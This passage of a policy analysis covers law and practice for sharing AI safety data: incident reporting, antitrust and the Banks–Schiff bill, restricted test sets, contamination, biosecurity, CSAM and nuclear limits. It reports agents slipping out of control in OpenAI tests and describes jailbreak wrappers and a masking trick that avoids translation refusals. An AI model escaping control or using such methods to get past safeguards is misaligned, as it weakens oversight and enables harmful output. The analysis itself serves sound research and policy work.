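Australia plans to introduce its legislation in 2027. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Piper Alderman, describes the plan, which includes a new regulator, independent evaluations and "significant penalties". The firm notes that one question has not been settled: whether the government could use a company's own report as evidence against it. A parliamentary committee wants to limit such use to encourage early reporting, and the government has agreed to explore the idea. Without any limit, a company that searches its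 records thoroughly risks more punishment than one that doesn't look. But complete immunity would let a careless company escape penalties by reporting its own failures. One compromise would be to protect the report but still let investigators demand the underlying records.

In November, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits the companies to give early warnings. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

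### Public incident databases

Researchers who study many incidents usually rely on public databases. Anyone can submit news stories and other reports to the AI Incident Database, where editors check them and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. These databases are useful for finding examples and recurring types of failure, but they are a poor guide to how common each type is, because journalists write mostly about incidents that are dramatic, easy to explain and visible from outside a company.

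Incidents inside AI companies reach the databases only if someone discloses them. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, accusing it of misleading people about how carefully it tests its models. Xinhua reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that agents had slipped out of control in more than 80 tests, while the public had heard about only 27. If that is right, researchers using public sources could have seen at most about a third of the cases. No court has tested the claim, and the two figures may use different definitions of an incident. In the reply quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI did not address the numbers. The company said it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that every major AI lab faced it.

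Selective reporting can make a careful company look worse than a careless one. Suppose that company A looks hard for incidents but publishes only some of them, while company B publishes everything it finds but hardly looks:

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that occurred | 100 | 200 |
| Incidents the company found | 80 | 20 |
| Incidents it published | 27 | 20 |

Company B had twice as many incidents as Company A, but a database would show fewer for B. If companies had to publish every incident they found, the database would show 80 for A and 20 for B, which would be even more misleading. A count is hard to interpret unless the company also states how many agent runs it examined, how it chose them and what it counted as an incident.

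Trends are unreliable for similar reasons. The Hugging Face attack led companies to search old records and disclose earlier incidents, so a chart by publication date would show a surge in autumn 2026 even if agents were behaving no worse. Charting incidents by when they happened avoids that mistake, but recent months will look safer than they were until companies have finished reviewing them. For example, the June total would not have included the Medicare breach until September.

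Confidential reports to governments may eventually fill some of the gaps. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. This will protect trade secrets, but outsiders won't be able to compare the summary with what each company has disclosed. For example, it would not show the difference that the attorney general alleges between OpenAI's private and public figures.

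## Competition law and sharing between rival companies

Companies that exchange jailbreaks and test each other's models also compete for customers. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) limits what competitors may agree on and sometimes what they may tell one another. In 2026, AI companies, senators and officials argued about whether it hinders safety work. Much of the argument was about agreements to slow AI development, which carry far more legal risk than sharing data.

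### What section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts read this as banning only unreasonable restraints. A company acting alone cannot break section 1, because an agreement needs at least two parties.

Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up customers, are illegal whatever the reason for them. Courts judge most others by the rule of reason, which usually works in three steps:

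1. The party that sues shows that the agreement substantially harms competition, for example by raising prices or reducing output or quality.
2. The companies show that the agreement also benefits competition, for example by improving their products.
3. The party that sues can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm. Otherwise, the court weighs the harm against the benefit.

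Rival companies can break the law by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. Suppose company A plans to launch a model in March and learns that company B will not launch before June. A can postpone its own launch, or spend less on it, without fear of losing customers to B. Courts are most suspicious of such exchanges when an industry has few competitors and the information concerns future plans. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so they have to be careful about what they tell each other.

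Safety helps as a defence only if it counts as a benefit to competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous construction, but the court held that a defence cannot rest on the claim that competition itself is harmful. Two AI companies that tell each other about a jailbreak can argue that both their products improve. If they agreed to delay their models because racing is dangerous, they would be arguing that competition is harmful, much as the engineers did.

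### A vulnerability, a test set and a release date

| What the companies exchange | Effect on competition | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| A newly found vulnerability | Each can repair its own model and still sets its own prices and plans | Low |
| A shared set of test prompts | Buyers can compare models more easily, but scores for unreleased models reveal a rival's progress | Low to moderate, depending on the rules |
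| Planned release dates | Each learns how long it can wait without losing customers | High |

A vulnerability report can still include commercial secrets, such as the name of an affected customer or the abilities of an unreleased model. Removing them lowers the legal risk and rarely makes the report less useful to the people fixing the flaw.

Sharing test prompts is riskier if the companies also share results or agree on what to do about them. If they promise one another not to release a model that fails the test, they have agreed to limit output. They can reduce the risk by having an independent body hold the scores and letting each company decide what score is good enough. Smaller developers also need fair access to the test, since a test that customers expect but only large companies can take would shut out competitors. An independent body could run the test for any developer that applies,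 to keep the prompts secret.

### Protection for cybersecurity information

In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce federal antitrust law, addressed a similar question about cyber threats. They said in a joint policy statement that properly designed sharing of information on these threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, this assurance covered technical material such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, but not information about prices, costs, output, customers or business plans.

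The 2014 statement describes how the two agencies expect to use their powers. Courts may find it persuasive, but it does not bind them or stop a customer or competitor from suing.

Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, private companies do not break antitrust law by exchanging "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for a cybersecurity purpose. The Act also protects them from lawsuits over the sharing if they follow its rules, which include removing personal information not directly related to the threat. It does not exempt price-fixing or other collusion.

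The Act was originally due to expire in September 2025. In late November 2026 it was in force under a short extension, and Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reported on 23 November that it would expire again on 11 December. The defence policy bill that the House of Representatives has passed would extend it to 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

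The Senate has not agreed to a long extension of the cyber information-sharing law. Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A Senate vote to begin debating the defence bill failed in July, and the midterm elections have left the bill's future uncertain, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

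Even while in force, the Act covers only some AI safety data. It defines a threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm the security of a computer system or the information on it. A flaw that lets an intruder copy a model's weights fits that definition well. A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to grow a pathogen may not, because the computer system works as usual and the danger is in the answer. According to MeriTalk, the House bill would add a definition of AI and address AI used for cybersecurity, but these changes would not clearly extend the Act to such a jailbreak.

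### The Banks–Schiff bill

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, tried to fill this gap with a U.S. Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information or assistance about six kinds of risk:

- theft, copying or use of AI by certain foreign powers, such as China, in ways that seriously threaten national security
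- substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- AI that escapes oversight or control
- AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these
- weak protection against intruders, including people who copy a model by querying it systematically

"Assistance" includes data, so companies could share test prompts as well as warnings. The table compares the bill with the 2015 Act. No court has ruled on these examples, so the entries are likely readings of the two texts.

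| Safety data | 2015 Act | Banks–Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw that exposes a model's weights | Covered | Covered if the danger is serious enough or a listed foreign power benefits |
| A jailbreak that produces instructions for a biological weapon | Doubtful | Covered |
| Test prompts about biological weapons | Not covered | Covered |
| Patterns of accounts used to copy a model | Uncertain | Covered if a listed foreign power is responsible |
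| Labels on hate speech or medical advice | Not covered | Not covered |

The bill exempts companies only if they act in good faith and no more than an insubstantial part of the exchange serves another purpose. A company that receives information must use it only for security and have internal controls to prevent other uses. If someone sues, the company must prove that it met the standard of good faith and purpose. A company might therefore have to go through a lawsuit to find out whether it was exempt.

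The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, describes it as a narrow safe harbour for sharing threat information and coordinating defences. But another clause would let companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce the same six risks. They would have to notify the Justice Department beforehand but would not need its approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers might never learn why several launches were delayed.

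Banks's office also says that the bill explicitly prohibits price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts. In the bill's text, those prohibitions apply only to the clause on exchanging information. Joint delays would be subject to the general requirement that safety be the only purpose. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a delay if the companies failed to prove that purpose, or if the delay was likely to increase the overall risks.

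In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio proposed a similar exemption for the defence bill in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies would have had to notify the FTC as well as the Justice Department, and either agency could have gone to court. The July bill leaves out the FTC.

The Banks–Schiff bill is S. 5105 in the Senate and H.R. 9914 in the House. By late August, FastDemocracy's page tracking the House version, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), showed no action beyond referral to the Judiciary Committee. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies by another route, the defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

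### The dispute over a waiver

The exemption became a public issue on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down together. He wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least make them possible. He said this would require the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI replied that companies could start reassuring the public without waiting for an exemption or new laws.

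The companies' request may have been broader than Amodei's wording suggested. Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies would use it to keep out competitors. Some smaller technology companies have also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest ones, according to PYMNTS. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

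Other officials said existing law was sufficient. Mondaq quotes three of them:

| Official | Position |
|---|---|
| Stanley Woodward, acting as head of the Justice Department's antitrust division | Existing law can accommodate safety work, and any AI company with a concern can have a meeting |
| Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division | Genuine collaboration on safety and security is already legal, and companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products |
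| Lina Khan, a former FTC chair | Existing law already deals with dangerous or defective products, and AI has no exemption from it |

These statements make a stronger case for sharing data than for slowing AI development. The details of a jailbreak or a warning about an attack closely resemble the technical information described in the 2014 statement. An agreement to train models more slowly limits output and innovation, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that it raises significant problems under the Sherman Act.

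Supporters of a joint slowdown reply that a company that stops alone loses customers to those that carry on. The government could address this problem without an antitrust exemption by imposing the same limits on every developer, and companies may lobby together for such rules without breaking antitrust law. Mandatory rules would also apply to companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. However, they would take longer to adopt and could be harder to change if the limits turned out to be wrong.

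An agency's promise not to sue doesn't stop customers from suing, and only Congress can take away their right to do so. A customer who wins an antitrust case can normally recover three times the loss. If an agreement cost each of 10 million subscribers $2 a month for a year, they would lose $240 million in total and could recover $720 million.

| Route | What it offers | Can customers still sue? |
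|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | General advice on what the agencies are unlikely to challenge | Yes |
| Justice Department business review letter or FTC advisory opinion | The agency's view of one specific plan | Yes |
| Notice under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Assessment under the rule of reason for joint research and some standard-setting | Yes, but usually only for their actual loss |
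| Exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill | A defence in court if the companies prove good faith and a security purpose | Yes, but they lose if the defence succeeds |

A business review letter combined with notice under the research Act would probably be enough for a shared test set. To request the letter, the companies would have to describe their plan in detail, including who could use the test and who would see the scores.

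Many antitrust specialists seem to prefer guidance to an exemption. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the unnamed experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber, a business group, chose the experts and did not say how many responded, so the responses are weak evidence of what the profession thinks.

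Woodward said in September that the Justice Department was considering new guidance, but it had apparently issued none by 17 November, when the Chamber's experts were still asking for it. In 2024 the department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. They are replacing them, but for now companies have less official advice than they had a few years ago.

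### The lawsuit over a slowdown

Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent everyone in the US who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making the subscriptions less valuable.

The subscribers' main evidence is public. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably to Amodei on the day he published. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

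The subscribers will have to show that the companies made an agreement and did not merely express the same opinion. Public praise for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement, especially if the companies never agreed how much to slow down or for how long. The July statement has a further weakness, because antitrust law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government. The subscribers will also have to show that an agreement made their subscriptions worse, which is difficult while companies continue to release new models.

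The case shows how quickly a private lawsuit can follow talk of coordination, whatever federal officials say about their own plans. According to reports, it does not challenge any sharing of jailbreaks, test prompts or incident records.

### EU competition law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and coordinated conduct that restrict competition. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors include a chapter on information exchange. When rivals exchange some kinds of future plans, such as prices or product features, regulators can treat the exchange as illegal without proving that it had any effect. A single meeting can be enough to break the law, and a company that receives such information without objecting is normally presumed to have used it.

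Companies can defend a restrictive agreement if it improves products or promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. They have to assess this themselves, although they can ask the Commission for informal guidance on a new question. A company that gets it wrong can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

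A technical warning about a vulnerability is therefore low-risk in Europe too, but telling a competitor about an unannounced model could be riskier than in the US. The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive, encourages companies to exchange information on threats but expects them to comply with competition law in doing so. An American exemption would not change the position in Europe, where the same companies sell the same models.

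### Whether antitrust law has stopped an exchange

Public claims that antitrust law prevents companies from sharing safety information come with almost no evidence. The press release from Banks's office quotes 16 supporters of the bill. Several say that antitrust law discourages companies from sharing, but none names an exchange that the law stopped. Google, the only leading AI developer among the 16, praises the bill for providing clear rules but doesn't name anything it had held back.

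The sponsors have evidence that companies face a common threat. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from its models. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, so many accounts may have looked ordinary on their own. This is a good reason for companies to compare records, but it does not show that antitrust law stops them from doing so.

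According to the April 2026 news report on copied models, uncertainty about competition law was limiting what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shared. This is the most specific sign that the law deters sharing, but the companies were still sharing some information. Members of the Frontier Model Forum also exchange jailbreaks and vulnerabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. Competition law has evidently not stopped companies from cooperating on safety, though it may have made their cooperation slower or narrower.

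Antitrust law may have stopped some exchanges even though no cases are known, because a lawyer's advice against an exchange is usually confidential and an exchange that never happens leaves no public trace. Companies can also blame antitrust law when they withhold information for commercial reasons. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, who supports the bill, said it would take away their "excuse for staying silent".

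Companies could provide better evidence of whether antitrust law prevents sharing by publishing a list of the data exchanges they abandoned, with the type of data and the legal concern for each but not the data itself. They could also ask the Justice Department to review one of these exchanges. If it approved the exchange and the companies still did not share the data, antitrust law was probably not the main obstacle.

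Researchers could also compare how much companies shared before, during and after each of the two lapses in the 2015 Act. A clear fall during the lapses would suggest that legal protection matters for sharing cybersecurity information, but it would not show whether companies feared antitrust law or other lawsuits. The same comparison would show little for AI safety data outside the Act, because the Act never protected companies that shared it.

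## Safety data that are withheld or may not lawfully be held

Developers and researchers withhold some safety data that they could lawfully share, mainly because dual-use data could help an attacker and because a test loses its value once models have trained on it.

The main objection to secrecy is that outsiders cannot check or improve hidden data. Outside teams could find the faulty labels in HH-RLHF because Anthropic had published the dataset, but if a hidden test has as many faults, only its owners can find them.

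### Three decisions about release

In October 2026, a team at ETH Zurich published a dataset of harmful prompts, MSAFETEMP, in full (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model*). To build it, they had a model replace the dangerous words in each English prompt with a labelled blank, such as "illicit substance", and translate the rest. This avoided most of the refusals that models give when asked to translate a harmful request. The model then filled the blanks with dangerous or harmless items, some of them specific to the local culture. This method turned 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix into about 1.8 million in 44 languages, and 200 from HarmBench into 216,486 in 60 languages.

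The release includes jailbreak wrappers, which are texts placed around a harmful request. Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that the data are dual-use, but argue that speakers of languages with little safety data are the least protected. Visitors must accept a content warning to view the dataset, but accepting it does not verify their identity, and the permissive licence lets anyone post a copy elsewhere.

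MLCommons keeps AILUMINATE's official grading prompts secret. It also hides the AI labellers that judge the answers, because a developer could otherwise use them as a filter and get a perfect score without making the model as safe as the score suggests. According to Ghosh and colleagues, MLCommons can replace official prompts with reserve ones and look for signs that models have adapted to the old set. It can also permanently ban a model whose developer breaks the rules, for example by training it to refuse questions on the tested topics.

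If a model is available only through its developer's servers, MLCommons has to send the hidden prompts there to run the test, and the developer could record them. Ghosh and colleagues list this as a known weakness.

In 2025, Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. They kept the questions off the internet and shared them with selected organisations, such as AI developers. OpenAI's o3 model answered 43.8% correctly, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own specialities. This result is surprising, so the quality of the questions matters, but readers have to take it largely on trust.

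| Data | What the makers released | To whom | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSAFETEMP | All prompts, wrappers and code | Anyone who accepts a warning | Better safety in neglected languages |
| AILUMINATE | A tenth of the practice prompts; the rest of them on request | Anyone; applicants | Keeping the official test unseen |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The questions, privately | Selected organisations | Preventing misuse and contamination |

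A test can also avoid the most dangerous material. WMDP, a 2024 set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons, is public because it leaves out sensitive information and tests knowledge related to a dangerous task instead of the task itself. Anyone can check the answers, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model could help with an attack than a high score on a test of the task itself.

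### Measuring contamination

Contamination, the presence of test items in training data, can happen without any intention to cheat. *PsychoSafe* (2026) trained models to refuse requests in a more supportive way and used SORRY-Bench, a public set of harmful requests, to test them. It found that 37 of the 440 test prompts (8.4%) were already in its training data, because both datasets drew on the same public sources, so it tested the models on only the other 403.

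Without access to the training data, researchers usually compare scores on old and new tests:

| Study | Model tested | Score on public data | Score on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GuardNet* (2026) | protectai-v2, an attack detector | F1 of 1.000 | F1 of 0.000 |
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) | Qwen3Guard-8B, a safety classifier | 91.0% correct | 33.8% correct |

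Neither drop is a reliable measure of contamination. In the first study, the public test overlapped with public data that the detector may have been trained on. But the detector was built to recognise prompt injection (instructions hidden in text that a model reads), and the second test consists mostly of plain requests, so the detector could miss all of those without having memorised anything. In the other study, the researchers wrote 145 new prompts that were less openly harmful than the 1,300 public ones, so the new prompts were also harder.

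*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested for contamination more directly, by hiding one of the answer options in a multiple-choice question and asking the model to supply it. This is much easier if the model has seen the question before. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 succeeded much more often on older public tests than on newly written ones. The results show that contamination is still likely in recent models, but the tests covered finance and machine learning, so they don't show how much it affects safety scores.

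AILUMINATE's design allows a better comparison, because MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool. The two sets should therefore be equally difficult, and a model that does much better on the practice set has probably been trained on it. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of the official prompts, and each set has 12,000 prompts, a gap of more than about 0.35 percentage points between the sets would be hard to explain by chance. MLCommons could publish this gap for every model without revealing any official prompts.

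### Measuring harm from open release

There is far less evidence on how much published safety data help attackers. The WildChat logs show that people copy jailbreak prompts word for word from the internet, but the logs don't show whether any of those prompts come from research datasets.

Neuwinger and colleagues' wrapped requests obtained harmful answers from Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, in 30.9% of cases, and from Qwen3.5-27B, another open model, in fewer than 0.1%. The wrappers came from PyRIT, an existing testing tool, so attackers could already get them. People who download an open model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. The additional harm from releasing MSAFETEMP is therefore probably smaller than these success rates suggest.

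The benefits are easier to measure, but uneven. After training on MSAFETEMP, a smaller Apertus model gave harmful answers to 1.4% of the multilingual HarmBench prompts, down from 10.3%. On two tests made by other teams, its rate of unsafe output fell from 0.7% to 0.1% on one and rose from 4.7% to 5.8% on the other. Its score on a mathematics test fell from 63.3% to 51.4%.

Open release also lets others correct the dataset. When safety experts checked samples in 11 languages, they agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "benign" ones. Some prompts that were meant to be harmless looked harmful to them. Other researchers can relabel those prompts because the dataset is public.

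Companies could measure misuse by searching their logs for the published wrappers before and after a release. More exact copies after the release would show that people were using the dataset, though some would come from researchers testing models.

### Levels of access for biological data

In biology, the concern extends to the data that scientists use to train specialised models. Some of these models learn from DNA or protein sequences in much the same way that chatbots learn from text. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose sorting such data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, according to what a model could learn from them:

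| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with verified identities |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval for each use |
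| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | Screening of users in advance |

Scientists would use data at the two highest levels inside a secure computing system. They would send their programs to the system instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Health researchers already use patient records this way, although not to train large AI models.

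An independent board would write the rules for both privately funded and government-funded scientists. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting them, a committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and researchers could appeal. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the models themselves.

The levels would leave most data open. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, estimates that about 1% of biological data would face new restrictions. According to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues describe the endorsement more narrowly, as support for data controls in general, and present the five levels as their own suggestion for implementing them.

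The best evidence for the proposal comes from Evo 2, an open model trained on DNA. Euronews (2026) reports that its developers left out viruses that infect people and other complex organisms, to make the model less useful for developing biological weapons. Evo 2 then did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. When some of the researchers behind the proposal trained it further on those viruses, it became better at predicting unseen viral sequences and at recognising variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. This shows that the training data affect what the model can do. However, the proposal covers only new data, so anyone can still retrain an open model on the sequences that are already public.

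Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they may have drawn the levels in the wrong places. They assume that the most dangerous abilities require laboratory measurements of what a virus does, but some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from its genetic sequence alone. If larger models can do this reliably, the sequences in level 1 will be more dangerous than the framework implies.

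Controls could also delay urgent research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and vaccine designers were using related data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the research from those weeks might have fallen under level 3 or 4. The proposal would lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel would have had to decide to lift them before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. A safer rule would lift them automatically when a new human disease appears and let the panel restore them later, although data released in the meantime could not be recalled.

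The levels would also affect safety tests. To test whether a model can predict which variants escape immunity, testers need measurements of variants that do. Those measurements would fall under one of the restricted levels, so fewer people could run the test or check its results.

### Images of child sexual abuse

Most countries make it a crime to create or possess sexual images of children, and good intentions are usually no defence. Each copy of a real photograph continues the harm to the child, and a broad exception for research could give offenders an excuse. The same laws make it hard to test whether image generators can produce such images, because a tester who succeeds may have committed a crime.

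British law on child sexual abuse images already covers those generated by AI. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the risk of prosecution kept developers from testing whether their models could produce such images. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, identified 3,443 AI-generated child sexual abuse videos in 2025, according to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The percentage increase in the factsheet implies that the charity found 13 in 2024.

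The 2026 Act makes it an offence to possess or supply a model adapted to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also creates a "Technology Testing Defence", which allows a minister to permit suitable organisations to hold these models for purposes such as testing what they can do. The government has said child-safety charities and technology companies could become authorised testers.

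The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of its provisions took effect on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's briefing *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The testing defence lets a minister authorise testers, so it protects no one until the minister uses that power. Before starting, a tester needs to confirm that the minister has done so and that the authorisation covers both the organisation and the planned test.

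US federal law has no comparable scheme for testers. It bans knowing possession of sexual images of real children, generated images that are indistinguishable from them, and images altered to show an identifiable child. Obscenity law covers some other generated images, including drawings. A person who has fewer than three images can avoid conviction by promptly destroying them or reporting them to the police, without showing them to anyone else. This does not help someone who produces images systematically. Online services must report apparent abuse material they find, but this duty does not give them permission to generate more.

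American developers therefore rely on indirect tests. They can check whether an image model produces sexual images of adults and whether it produces ordinary images of children. A model that can do both may be able to combine them, so a developer can remove either kind of image from the training data without attempting the illegal combination. Text is legally easier to test, although some written material can also be obscene. AILUMINATE includes 1,000 prompts on child sexual exploitation in each of its two sets and covers only written answers.

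The law also affects people who collect training data. In 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched for child abuse material in LAION-5B, a public list of links to more than five billion images. He compared digital fingerprints of the images with those of known abuse material and had child-protection organisations verify the matches, so that he did not have to look at the images. The organisations confirmed more than 1,000 matches. Anyone who had downloaded the full set of images had probably acquired some abuse material unknowingly.

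### Nuclear secrets

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons unless the government has declassified it. The government may share this information only with people who have a security clearance and need it for their work. The Act's wording also covers information that a private person works out without seeing any government document, although the courts have never settled how far the government can enforce this.

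An AI company's ordinary staff therefore can't write the most revealing test questions. Even if they guessed a good question, they would not know whether the model's answer was correct, and an official who told them might be disclosing a secret.

Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons. NNSA staff began testing Claude for nuclear risks in 2024. The agency later gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be dangerous, written so that people without clearances could use it. Anthropic had a model write several hundred harmful and harmless prompts based on the list, trained a classifier to tell them apart, and adjusted it in response to the agency's comments.

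In August 2025, Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts in a test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Those results are promising but limited, because the test prompts were synthetic and based on the same list as the classifier. The test also used only a few hundred prompts, which is too few to measure rare mistakes. If a classifier flags none of 100 harmless prompts, its true false-alarm rate could still be up to 3%, which would be far too high across millions of real conversations. Outsiders can check this kind of classifier against public knowledge, but only the government can tell whether the list omits something important.

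### Export controls

Safety data can fall under export controls even if they never leave the country. Under US Commerce Department rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". This can happen when an employee lets a foreign colleague read a document or explains a method to them aloud. Permanent residents and people with refugee status are exempt. The State Department has similar rules for technical data about weapons.

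Suppose a company hires a biologist to write test questions, and one answer describes an unpublished method for producing a controlled pathogen. Depending on the technology and the country, the company might need a licence to let an engineer from another country read that answer or to send it to annotators abroad.

The Commerce Department's export rules generally do not cover published information or research that scientists intend to publish, so a question based on a textbook is usually safe to share. But a developer who keeps a test secret to prevent misuse cannot rely on the exception for published information, and sharing any new technical details in the test may require a licence. WMDP avoided this problem by checking its questions against the export rules before publishing them.

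### Terms of use and licences

Contracts also restrict what people can do with safety data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers to use their models' outputs to develop competing models. These terms clearly cover a rival chatbot, but it is less clear whether they cover a safety classifier or a set of labels that others might use to train one. For example, GPT-5, Claude and other models labelled the BabelSafe benchmark, and someone who downloads it could train a model on those labels.

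A contract normally binds only those who accepted it. A company could therefore act against a research team that broke its terms, but might have no claim against someone who later downloads the team's dataset. Copyright may not help the company either, because US law does not protect text written entirely by a machine.

Neuwinger and colleagues largely avoided this uncertainty by having open models write and judge the MSAFETEMP prompts. They used a commercial model, Google's Gemini, only to check the lists of local people, groups and events that supplied cultural details.

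Dataset licences can cause problems when developers combine sources. HH-RLHF's licence allows commercial use, but PKU-SafeRLHF's does not. A company that trains a product on both has to follow the stricter licence, remove the restricted data or get permission. Licences mostly affect companies and universities that want to obey the law, and do little to stop criminals.

### Protecting researchers who test models

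Most companies' terms also forbid users to bypass safeguards or request harmful content, which is what red-teamers do. A company can suspend an outside researcher's account for this or threaten to sue. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. An independent body could decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics.

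Longpre and colleagues argued that fear of suspension discourages research. Nobody knows how many studies researchers have abandoned for this reason. Companies could provide some evidence by publishing how many suspended users appealed on the grounds that they were doing research, and how many of those users got their accounts back.

Public authorities have given researchers only partial protection. In 2022, the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to use the main federal hacking law to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not cover researchers who look for biased or dangerous answers rather than security flaws. In 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against a copyright exemption for research on AI models, largely because it found that the obstacles came from companies' control over access to their services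 rather than from the copyright rule.

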